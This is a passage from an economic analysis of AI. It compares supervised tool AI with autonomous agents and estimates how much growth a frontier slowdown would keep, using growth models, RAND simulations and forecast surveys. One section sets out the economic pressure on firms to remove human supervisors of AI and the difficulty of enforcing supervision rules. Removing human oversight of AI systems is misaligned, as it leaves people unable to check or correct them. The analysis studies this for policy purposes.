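Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It applies to a whole economy if output needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. Workers whose tasks AI takes over then move to the remaining tasks, and output can rise until those tasks have absorbed everybody:

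maximum output ÷ original output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work that AI does)

| Share of work that AI does | Maximum output, compared with before | Yearly growth if the rise takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |

Supervised AI could therefore bring transformative growth for two decades if people had to do only a tenth of today's work. Existing AI is far from that. By earlier estimates, firms will use it for a fifth of all work, and even if it took over that fifth completely, output would rise by no more than a quarter.

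Growth from this source also ends when the human share of the work stops shrinking. Output doubles only if each unit needs half as much human work as before. If the economy doubled every year, the fastest growth Plan A allows, each unit would need less than 1 percent of the original human work after seven years. People could still be in charge by then, but they could check only a little of the work.

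How much a supervision rule limits growth depends on how much human time it requires. If the accountant checks one set of accounts in a hundred, the tool is still supervised in a sense, but economically it is close to autonomous. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, the paper behind Epoch AI's review, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) treat required supervision as work that AI cannot take over. They think such a requirement could plausibly prevent growth of 30 percent a year if it left a quarter of all tasks to people and the other tasks were poor substitutes for those. Sytsma's "Tool World" is a calibrated version of the same limit.

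The limit also gives firms a reason to remove the supervisor. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives the example of a program that trades shares at high speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the program can never become more than twice as fast, and a rival without an overseer will beat it. The gain from removing the person grows as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human errors that the opposing computer could exploit.

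Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. Language models are a partial counterexample, since they learn a great deal from a fixed collection of text before they act. The economic argument doesn't depend on agents being more intelligent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

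This pressure is a bigger problem for a policy that permits only tools than for a frontier slowdown, which would let firms run agents on older models. Branwen concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. A government that required supervision would have to enforce that rule against firms that could make more money without supervision.

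### Labour that savings can buy

Removing supervisors explains how output could rise a great deal, but not why it would keep rising fast. Growth theorists' explanation for continued fast growth depends on AI being a kind of labour that people can buy with their savings, as they already buy factories and machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard production function and count AI systems as workers:

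output = A × (human workers + AI workers)^0.7 × capital^0.3

Here A is total factor productivity. Doubling capital alone raises output by about 23 percent, but doubling both capital and the total number of workers doubles output. The larger output pays for more AI workers and machines. This growth can continue at a steady rate even if nobody invents anything new.

That rate depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about $15,000 per worker, based on 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, an economy that invests a fifth of its output would grow by about 30 percent a year. Their estimate of the brain's computation could easily be ten times too low, which would raise the cost to $150,000 per worker. The same formula would then give growth of only about 6 percent, and replacing worn-out chips and machines might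 offset most of that. The $15,000 figure also leaves out the cost of robots. However, the cost per worker could fall, because chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years and AI might come to need less computation than a brain does for the same work.

New ideas can make growth speed up instead of just staying high. The usual equation for them is:

growth rate of A = constant × (research input)^λ ÷ A^φ

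Dividing by A^φ represents diminishing returns, because new discoveries get harder to make as more are made. In the US economy, λ ÷ φ is roughly 0.32, so doubling the research input eventually raises A by about 25 percent. This effect is weak while the number of researchers grows slowly. But if AI can do both research and ordinary work, an economy that doubles its investment in everything doubles its output through extra workers and machines, and better technology then raises that output by another 25 percent. Output reaches 2.5 times its original level, which can fund an even larger round of investment.

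In this model, growth accelerates if β + λ ÷ φ is greater than 1, where β is the combined exponent on everything that savings can buy. Without AI workers, savings can buy only capital, so β is about 0.3. Since λ ÷ φ is about 0.32, the sum is about 0.62 and growth does not accelerate. With AI workers, β could be close to 1 and needs to exceed only 0.68, so the argument holds even if land and other fixed resources matter a good deal. Most of the rise in β comes from replacing ordinary labour, which fits Erdil and Barnett's view that broad automation is worth more than automating research.

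Very fast growth might not require fully general AI. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) derive a condition for growth to accelerate, which depends on the shares of production and research tasks that machines can do. If the two shares are equal and ideas get harder to find at the US rate, the threshold is about three-quarters of all tasks, including those that ordinary machines already do. But this result assumes that doing more of one task can fairly easily make up for doing less of another, so no task is a strict bottleneck. Elsewhere in the paper, Korinek and Suh assume the opposite, as do most economists who study AI and growth.

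### When the last human tasks matter most

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can make up for another. When it is zero, output needs tasks in fixed proportions. When it is below one, every task is essential, so even an infinite amount of some tasks gives only finite output. When it is one or higher, that limit disappears.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue that growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research, but can remain ordinary even under nearly complete automation if some essential tasks stay with people. In their words, growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They connect this to the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which services that are slow to improve, such as nursing, take up a rising share of spending as an economy grows.

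In Korinek and Suh's simulations, growth depends heavily on the tasks machines have not yet taken over. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them and assume an elasticity of 0.5. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, output grows by about 2 percent a year. If they finish within 20 years, growth settles at 18 percent a year. The 18 percent figure follows from the productivity they assume for machines and is not a forecast. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. After an adjustment, growth again depends on how fast machines take over the harder tasks.

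Korinek and Suh also consider a government that holds back automation to keep wages growing. In their 20-year scenario, it starts in year 14. Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy loses almost 100 percent of what it could have produced. This government still lets machines take over more tasks every year, so a complete halt would presumably reduce output more.

Not all human work has to be a bottleneck. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and "supplementary" if growth can continue while the amount stays fixed. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, suggests energy, logistics, security and science as examples of the first, and hospitality, literature and judging court cases as examples of the second. Once AI can do all bottleneck work and compute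 is plentiful, production changes to:

output = A × (compute + human labour measured in compute)

People and computers multiply each other's output before AGI but only add to it afterwards, so output then grows as fast as compute does, even if the human workforce never grows. A worker is then worth the computation needed to replace them. Some supplementary work would add separately to output without holding back growth.

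If AI also does science, output grows faster than compute. If ideas get harder to find at the US rate, compute growth of 20 percent a year would give output growth of about 26 percent. Restrepo concludes that this need not lead to ever-accelerating growth, mainly because he assumes compute grows at a fixed rate. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, higher output can fund more compute.

If Restrepo is right, a supervision rule would reduce growth much less if it applied only to supplementary work. Keeping human judges in every court, for example, would barely affect long-run growth. But anyone worried about losing control of AI would most want people in charge of energy, security and research, which Restrepo lists as bottlenecks.

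### The case from weak links

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford and one of Aghion's co-authors, thinks these bottlenecks will keep AI's effect on growth modest for a long time. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes him pointing out that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he writes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

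Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, quantify this using an elasticity of 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, and an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by less than 2 percent. They take cognitive work to be a third of GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only 18 percent.

Both results depend heavily on their assumptions. The second calculation does not move the freed workers to other jobs. If they moved into physical work and doubled the labour there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. The elasticity matters even more. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), calibrated models of AI-driven growth usually use a value between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily capital has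 replaced labour in the past. Nobody has measured the elasticity for an economy in which AI does most cognitive work.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports 13 percent growth by 2040 in a later version of the fast case. So even the sceptics' model produces transformative growth within 15 years, but only if the whole economy changes as quickly as computing has.

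The replies mostly concern how long people will remain the weak links. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match human workers around the end of this decade. The elasticity would then matter little, because humans would no longer do most of the tasks that still limited output. That would bring at least 30 percent growth by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation over all tasks in a set pattern, although companies would have strong reasons to direct it at bottlenecks. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers and no way for AI to improve itself. Coey admits that suggesting these additions is much easier than building a model with them. A model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), does allow explosive growth despite bottlenecks if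 automation spreads fast enough.

William Nordhaus, a Nobel-winning economist at Yale, reasoned in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) that if computers were about to cause runaway growth, economic statistics should already show some signs of it, such as productivity growth speeding up and capital earning a rising share of income. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that such an acceleration was not near.

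These tests are good evidence that runaway growth had not begun, but weak evidence about what later AI could do. Nordhaus's data predate generative AI. Erdil and Besiroglu also show that when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, automating them at a constant rate brings slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end, because the tasks not yet automated limit total output. An economy on that path would fail Nordhaus's tests most of the time before growth took off.

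### Resources, laws and what people want to buy

Even an unlimited supply of AI workers would need energy, land and factories. Korinek and Suh find that if a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for a tenth of output, and technology does not improve, the economy eventually stops growing. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that such limits exist but think they are too distant to prevent a long period of fast growth. They calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that towns and cities cover only 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even with no gains in efficiency, output could then grow about a hundredfold, which would take nearly 18 years at 30 percent a year.

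How fast people could build is a more serious question. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year for long periods and roughly 15 percent at its peak, so 30 percent growth would require building about twice as fast as the fastest precedent. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help people build faster, but nobody has seen an economy build that fast.

Laws could also hold growth back, for instance by barring AI from hospitals and courtrooms unless a person supervises it. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because the gains from breaking them would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving, but smugglers got both out and the government gave up. A frontier slowdown could fail the same way, since other countries would have similar reasons to evade it. But if governments heavily restricted AI's use even without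 a slowdown, full-speed development would bring smaller gains, so a slowdown would give up less.

Finally, people may want some services only from other people, just as they want to watch human chess players even though computers play better. Suppose a quarter of all tasks had to stay human and other goods were poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of one third. Output could still rise eightfold according to Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, or an average of 23 percent a year if it took ten years. They consider those assumptions pessimistic, and under the ones they prefer, output could rise a thousandfold or more. Such large figures mean little, because the formula assumes that AI can supply unlimited amounts of everything else.

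### Bottlenecks limit tools too

If bottlenecks are strong, general autonomous AI adds less than its supporters expect, so slowing frontier AI means giving up less. But the same bottlenecks reduce what tools and older models can add.

The table below illustrates this. AI does half of all work under the slowdown, which is a generous assumption for existing AI, and either 75 or 95 percent at full speed. In every case, workers move freely to the remaining tasks and AI's work is unlimited and free, so the figures are upper limits on output.

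| Elasticity of substitution | Output if AI does 50% | Output if AI does 75% | Output if AI does 95% | Retained share if full speed means 75% | Retained share if full speed means 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times | 33% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 72 times | 27% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 16 times | 400 times | 20% | 1% |

Stronger bottlenecks raise the share of the gain that the slowed economy keeps, but that share stays below one half even in the most favourable row. With fixed proportions, the slowed economy keeps most of the gain only if full-speed AI would still leave at least a third of all work to people.

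Slow automation supports the claim much more than strong bottlenecks do. If automation continues its past pattern, Jones and Tonetti's simulation shows no visible difference for 75 years between machines eventually doing every task and people keeping 3 percent of them forever. A permanent ban on automating the last few tasks would then cost almost nothing this century. A broader slowdown could also cost little. Existing AI could preserve half of the 13 percent gain by 2060 by adding less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is less than executives expect from AI over the next three years. In the fast simulation, the ban would matter within a few decades.

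Another result in the same paper counts against the claim. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, US businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their TFP growth up to 2023. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them. If AI is how that process continues, even ordinary growth of about 2 percent a year may depend on AI taking over more work.

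The estimate depends on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks machines were doing in each year. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated advantage over people in yearly productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. A frontier slowdown is also less drastic than a freeze on automation, because firms could still use existing models to automate more tasks. The two would become similar only once firms ran out of such tasks.

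### Generality, autonomy and scale

The growth models don't separate generality from autonomy. In most of them, either people or machines do each task, and checking a machine's work is one more task. AI that can do every task, including the checking, is autonomous by definition. Growth then depends on how much work is left to people, whether because AI can't do it or because the law reserves it for them.

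Generality is decisive in Korinek and Suh's main simulations and in Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth takes off only as machines take over the last essential tasks. In Restrepo's model, AI only needs to be general enough to do all bottleneck work. Scale then determines how fast the economy grows, through the growth of compute in Restrepo's model and through the cost of an AI worker in Erdil and Besiroglu's.

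AI needs both generality and scale to speed up growth much. If a model can do only some tasks, running more copies soon creates bottlenecks in the rest, such as more drafts than people have time to check. General AI would also do little for growth if there were too few chips to run it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force.

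None of these growth models separates frontier AI from other AI. In them, the effect of a frontier slowdown on growth depends on whether existing AI models, run in larger numbers and combined with robots and narrow systems, could eventually take over the remaining bottleneck tasks. If so, very fast growth might still occur, but only because general autonomous AI had been developed another way. Otherwise, people would keep control of those tasks, and growth would be limited by how much of that work they could do.

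## Models and forecasts that compare the two paths

Growth theory explains why keeping people in charge of bottleneck tasks would slow growth, but not how large the loss would be by a particular date. A RAND simulation, a survey of economists and a set of scenarios from Anthropic all provide numbers, but none directly models a frontier slowdown. Estimating the share of AI's economic gains that a slowdown would keep therefore takes some extra arithmetic.

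### What AI may do in Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma's report for RAND, a US research organisation, follows an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two versions. In Tool World, AI can only assist human researchers. They produce more ideas, technology improves faster, and output per worker rises. In Agent World, AI agents also do research and ordinary work on their own, and firms get more agents by buying compute. The two production functions are:

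Tool World: output = capital^0.35 × (A × human workers)^0.65

Agent World: output = capital^0.35 × (A × (human workers + ω × AI agents))^0.65

Here A is the level of technology and ω is the number of people one agent can replace. The human workforce grows by less than 1 percent a year in both worlds, so savings can buy labour only in Agent World. Sometime between 2026 and 2030, agents become able to copy themselves, and their number then rises faster as compute gets cheaper.

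Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each time drawing the uncertain parameters at random from a range. There is good evidence for the parameters that describe the ordinary economy, such as capital's share of income, but most of those that describe AI are guesses, and Sytsma grades them as such.

| Parameter | Range | Sytsma's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Extra research from giving a human researcher AI tools | 10 to 90% | Weakly grounded |
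| Share of GDP spent on new compute | 0.3 to 10% | Weakly grounded |
| Ordinary workers one agent can replace | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Human researchers one agent can replace | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of compute | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Year when agents can start copying themselves | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| How strongly cheaper compute speeds up the copying | 0.1 to 1.0 | Pure speculation |
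| Change in the difficulty of research as agents take it over | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

How far Agent World pulled ahead depended most on the number of agents per unit of compute. At the favourable end of the range, an agent needs roughly as much computation as one estimate for a human brain working full time, and at the other end it needs a thousand times as much. Spending on compute and the agents' skill at research also mattered a lot, while the remaining parameters mattered much less. Nobody has been able to measure the three most important parameters well.

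### How much tools keep by 2045

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster in 98 percent of the simulations. In the other 2 percent, where agents were inefficient and compute was scarce, Tool World grew faster by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This can happen partly because human researchers get no help from tools in Sytsma's equation for research in Agent World, so with very few agents, Agent World can produce less research than Tool World.

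On average, tools add 0.03 to GDP in 2045 and agents add 2.68, so tools deliver about 1 percent of the gain from agents. A few simulations in which Agent World becomes enormously rich raise the average for agents. At the median growth rate of 4.6 percent, agents add about 0.72, and tools deliver about 4 percent of that gain.

Sytsma also compared simulations by the share of AI agents in the research workforce. When agents made up less than a quarter of the workforce, Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World. When they made up at least 90 percent, Agent World grew far faster by 2045, although Sytsma's figure for the difference varies within the report from 15 to more than 30 percentage points a year. Raising the share from 50 to 90 percent added much more growth than raising it from 10 to 50 percent. Sytsma attributes this to the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which only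 a very large research workforce can make up for.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. The number of human researchers is the same in every case, so the research workforce doubles when agents make up half of it and grows tenfold when they make up 90 percent. Raising the agents' share from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the workforce by 1.8, while raising it from 50 to 90 percent multiplies it by five. The simulations with the most AI researchers also have cheap agents and plenty of compute, so they have many AI workers in ordinary production too, which makes it hard to tell how much of the extra growth comes from research. Still, if AI did only a quarter of all research, the research workforce would be a third larger than without it, which would add little to growth in this model.

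### Why tools can keep 83 percent of output but 1 percent of the gain

Sytsma also calculates how much more output Tool World would need to be as good as Agent World. The calculation covers all output from 2025 to 2045 and discounts later output by 8 percent a year. It assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that a 10 percent rise in income is worth the same to a rich society as to a poor one. On these assumptions, Tool World would need 21 percent more output, so it already has about 83 percent (1 ÷ 1.21) of Agent World's discounted output.

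The 83 percent is consistent with a retained share of 1 percent because it is a share of total output, not of AI's gain. It also covers the whole period, including the years before Agent World starts to pull away, which happens within 10 to 15 years in most simulations. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only 21 cents. Logarithmic utility also gives little weight to the few simulations with enormous growth.

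If output grows steadily at 1.8 percent a year without AI, discounted output over the period is about 12.4 times the output of 2025. Tools add about 0.15 to that figure and agents about 2.8, so tools keep about 5 percent of the gain even with discounting.

| | Share of total output kept | Share of AI's gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2045 alone | 28% | 1% |
| Discounted output, 2025 to 2045 | 83% | 5% |

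To justify forgoing agents, Tool World's safety benefits would have to be worth 21 percent, or about two and a half years of output at the 2025 level. For a planner who strongly dislikes risk, the requirement falls to 10 percent, or 1.2 years of output, because such a planner cares most about the simulations in which agents add little. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if forgoing agents would help prevent a catastrophe. But if the growth gap lasts beyond 2045, the benefits would have to be worth between 2.4 and 7.7 years of output, depending on the planner's attitude to risk.

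This evidence supports the claim that people could give up most of AI's economic gains for 20 years and still have most of the income they would otherwise have had, but not the claim that tools keep most of those gains.

### What the RAND model leaves out

In Tool World, tools directly help only researchers, so an accountant who prepares accounts in half the time adds nothing to output. The average simulation assumes that tools make a researcher about 50 percent more productive, the same assumption as in the earlier table on narrow research tools. The resulting 0.2 points of extra growth is at the bottom of that table's range.

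Sytsma notes that this result is close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.10 to 0.16 points a year. The similarity is a coincidence, because Acemoglu's estimate comes from AI making ordinary tasks cheaper, which Tool World leaves out. A fuller model would add the two effects together.

Agent World, by contrast, makes assumptions that favor large economic gains. Its agents are perfect substitutes for people, and each is at least as productive as the average worker. They never cause serious harm, and the people they replace find other useful things to do immediately and at no cost. The model has no explicit limit on electricity, although some simulations have thousands of times as many agents as people. Sytsma therefore describes the results as an upper bound on the economic benefits. The benefits could still exceed that bound if agents turn out cheaper to run than the model allows or make research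 easier.

The table shows how the retained share changes if tools add more to growth, while Agent World stays as Sytsma modelled it.

| Points tools add to growth each year | GDP in 2045 compared with no AI | Share of agents' mean gain | Share of agents' median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, as in the model | +3% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.7, as in the earlier examples | +15% | 5% | 20% |
| 1.0 | +22% | 8% | 30% |
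| 1.6 | +37% | 14% | 51% |

If tools added a full point of growth a year, they would keep a much larger share of the median gain, but still well under half. To keep half, they would have to add about 1.6 points a year for two decades. Anthropic's 2025 estimate for existing models was slightly higher, at 1.8 points, but it covered only one decade and was probably too optimistic. The shares in the table are also somewhat too high, because people in Agent World could use the same tools.

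A frontier slowdown should also do better than Tool World because it would allow agents that run on older models. Neither of Sytsma's worlds includes these agents. Agent World includes only agents at least as productive as an average person, and Sytsma says existing systems may be less productive than that. An economy with many such agents would fall between the two worlds. The finding about partial use suggests it might be much closer to Tool World, at least if the agents could do only a small part of the work.

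### What economists expect from slower and faster progress

In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030 and asked people to forecast the US economy under each.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

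The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 people with a record of very accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public. Only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, and the researchers adjusted their answers for experience and region.

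Economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance on average, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The slow scenario is the closest to a frontier slowdown, though a freeze now would start from better models than the economists had when they answered. The published GDP figures don't cover that scenario, but the labour productivity forecasts do. The retained shares in the table are based on those forecasts and on an assumed productivity growth rate of 1.67 percent a year without AI, the baseline in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

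| AI progress by 2030 | Productivity growth, forecast for 2030 | Productivity growth, forecast for 2050 | Share of the gain that slow progress keeps, 2030 | Share of the gain that slow progress keeps, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Moderate | 2.5% | 3.0% | 40% | 25% |
| Rapid | 3.2% | 4.0% | 22% | 14% |

These are shares of AI's extra growth in a given period. They stay below one half throughout, but they depend on how fast productivity would grow without AI. If that rate were only 1.4 percent, slow progress would keep 55 percent of the moderate scenario's gain around 2030 and 38 percent around 2050, compared with 33 and 23 percent of the rapid scenario's gain. Slow progress would keep half of the rapid scenario's extra growth in 2050 only if productivity would not grow at all without AI.

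Two features of the survey affect these shares in opposite directions. The slow scenario describes AI only up to 2030, so people who forecast the economy of 2050 could assume that AI kept improving for another 20 years. A permanent freeze would presumably do worse. But economists also forecast that 59.2 percent of adults would be in the labour force in 2050 under slow progress, against 55 percent under rapid progress. The larger workforce would offset roughly 0.3 percentage points a year of the difference in productivity growth.

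Even the rapid scenario has far less growth than Agent World. In that scenario, economists expect GDP to grow 3.3 percent a year from 2025 to 2029 and 3.5 percent a year from 2045 to 2049, while the AI professionals expect 3.7 and 5.3 percent. No group's forecast is close to the 30 percent growth that Epoch AI calls explosive. By 2050, rapid progress would make the economy 25 percent larger than in economists' overall forecast, which already includes substantial AI progress. In the RAND simulations, by contrast, the 2045 economy is more than three times as large with agents as with tools.

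The AI in the rapid scenario could do most of what Sytsma's agents do, so differences in AI capability don't explain most of the gap between these two sources. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that important technologies have taken decades to spread. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. If they are right, a slowdown would reduce total output by much less, although it could still eliminate more than half of AI's contribution.

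The economists are far from certain, however. Their typical range for growth in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario is 1 to 7 percent a year. Karger and colleagues attribute only about 5 percent of the variation in all the experts' GDP growth forecasts to whether rapid progress happens. Most of the rest comes from uncertainty and disagreement about how the economy would develop at a given level of AI progress. The survey is therefore better evidence of what economists believe than of what a slowdown would cost.

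### Anthropic's scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, which Anthropic's institute published in September 2026, are useful because they separate what AI can do from how much people use it. The authors attach no probabilities to them. The scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 but differ widely by 2030. The starting estimates are that people use AI for parts of tasks that make up about 14 percent of work, and that within those tasks they use it about a tenth of the time.

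| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

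The authors also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expect from AI and fed the answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Growth in that scenario averages about 3.3 percent a year from 2024 to 2030, the same rate economists forecast for 2025 to 2029 if AI comes to surpass people at most work. But the economists expect growth to stay near that rate for decades, while in the substantial scenario it reaches 5.4 percent by 2030.

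In the earlier comparison, a slowed economy followed the modest scenario and kept a fifth or a twentieth of the gain. That comparison also assumes that people use AI much less often, which a frontier slowdown would not necessarily cause. The paper approximates the TFP gain by multiplying the same four factors as the earlier task formula, so it is possible to change one factor at a time.

Labour's share of income is 0.6, and the gain on each use enters as a logarithm, so a 57 percent gain counts as 0.45. For the substantial scenario this gives:

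0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

That is a TFP gain of about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because firms also invest in more capital.

Suppose a freeze keeps the gain from each use of AI at its mid-2026 level, but people still come to use AI as often as they would have without the freeze. The share of the TFP gain that is kept then depends on how many tasks existing models can already help with.

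| Share of tasks within existing models' reach | Full speed is modest | Full speed is substantial | Full speed is extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, where people already use AI | 70% | 36% | 16% |
| 20%, as in the modest scenario in 2030 | 100% | 52% | 23% |
| As high as at full speed in 2030 | 100% | 78% | 56% |

There is some reason to take the bottom row seriously. Korinek and colleagues based the 2030 figures for AI's reach on a 2024 study that rated how many tasks language models could speed up with suitable software. Existing models may therefore be able to help with many tasks that few people use them for yet. If so, a freeze could keep most of AI's gains up to 2030, even compared with the extreme scenario. This is the strongest support for the claim in any of these models.

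It depends, though, on people using frozen models as often as they would have used better ones. If they used them half as often, every share in the table would halve, and the retained share would be one half only if the full-speed path were modest. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI does 90 percent of its work without a person, and firms may not trust existing models to do that much alone.

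Ending the comparison in 2030 also favors the slower path. If each scenario's growth rate stayed at its 2030 level, the modest path would keep about 13 percent of the substantial path's GDP gain by 2035, down from 19 percent in 2030. The authors stop in 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. They also leave out most of the ways AI could speed up its own development, and even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. The omitted effects matter little for the next few years, but they make up much of what general autonomous AI would add later.

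## What a slowdown of limited length costs

Giving up general autonomous AI is a much larger loss than delaying it. In Sytsma's Tool World, autonomous agents never arrive, whereas Amodei's pacing, Larsen and Dean's compute cap, and Plan A would only postpone more capable AI. If growth still speeds up eventually, a temporary slowdown may keep most of AI's gains, even if a permanent halt would lose nearly all of them.

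### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose an economy grows slowly until general autonomous AI arrives and fast afterwards. A policy delays that change by d years, and growth then jumps straight to the fast rate. From then on the delayed economy grows exactly as fast as it would have without the policy, so it stays behind by a fixed proportion:

output with the delay ÷ output without it = ((1 + slow growth) ÷ (1 + fast growth))^d

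In Sytsma's simulations, growth averaged 5.8 percent a year with agents and 2.0 percent with tools. At those rates, a two-year delay leaves output at every later date about 7 percent lower than it would have been without the delay, and a ten-year delay leaves it about 31 percent lower. If AI would raise annual growth from 5 to 30 percent, a two-year delay leaves output about 35 percent lower.

The table adds the retained share, again assuming growth of 1.8 percent a year without AI.

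| Growth with and without general autonomous AI | Delay | Later output is lower by | Retained share after 20 years | Retained share after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% and 2.0% | 2 years | 7% | 87% | 91% |
| 5.8% and 2.0% | 10 years | 31% | 43% | 61% |
| 30% and 5% | 2 years | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| 30% and 5% | 10 years | 88% | 11% | 12% |

In the long run, the slowed economy keeps most of the gain if the delay is shorter than about 19 years at the lower growth rates, or a little over 3 years at the higher ones. Better use of existing AI during the delay helps only slightly. If that raised growth from 2.0 to 2.5 percent, a two-year delay would cost 6 percent instead of 7.

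If a slowdown cuts annual growth from 30 to 5 percent for two years, people reach any given income about 1.6 years late. The percentage gap in output stays constant only while the growth rate does, and would widen if growth kept accelerating. If growth eventually fell back to 2 percent because resources ran short, a lag of 1.6 years would amount to only about 3 percent of output.

### Whether AI could catch up

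The formula assumes that AI progress resumes where it stopped. Progress might instead be unusually fast after a slowdown, because researchers could use the chips and ideas that had accumulated. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that rapid progress would follow a limit on training compute only if progress could return most of the way to where it would have been, and either the limit ended suddenly or companies evaded it.

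*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), illustrates how much lost time a company could regain as its compute grows. It models an AI company that, at full speed, would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The company's compute doubles every six months, and its research speed rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Halving the share of compute for capabilities research delays AI that outperforms top experts by 4.1 months. If compute didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

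Gan's equations also imply that a company could stop capabilities research for the first year and finish only about five months late, as long as its compute kept growing. It would resume with four times as much compute and do in 11 months what would otherwise have taken 18. If annual economic growth rises from 5 to 30 percent once the company finishes, the pause would lower later output by about 9 percent, compared with 19 percent for a full year's delay.

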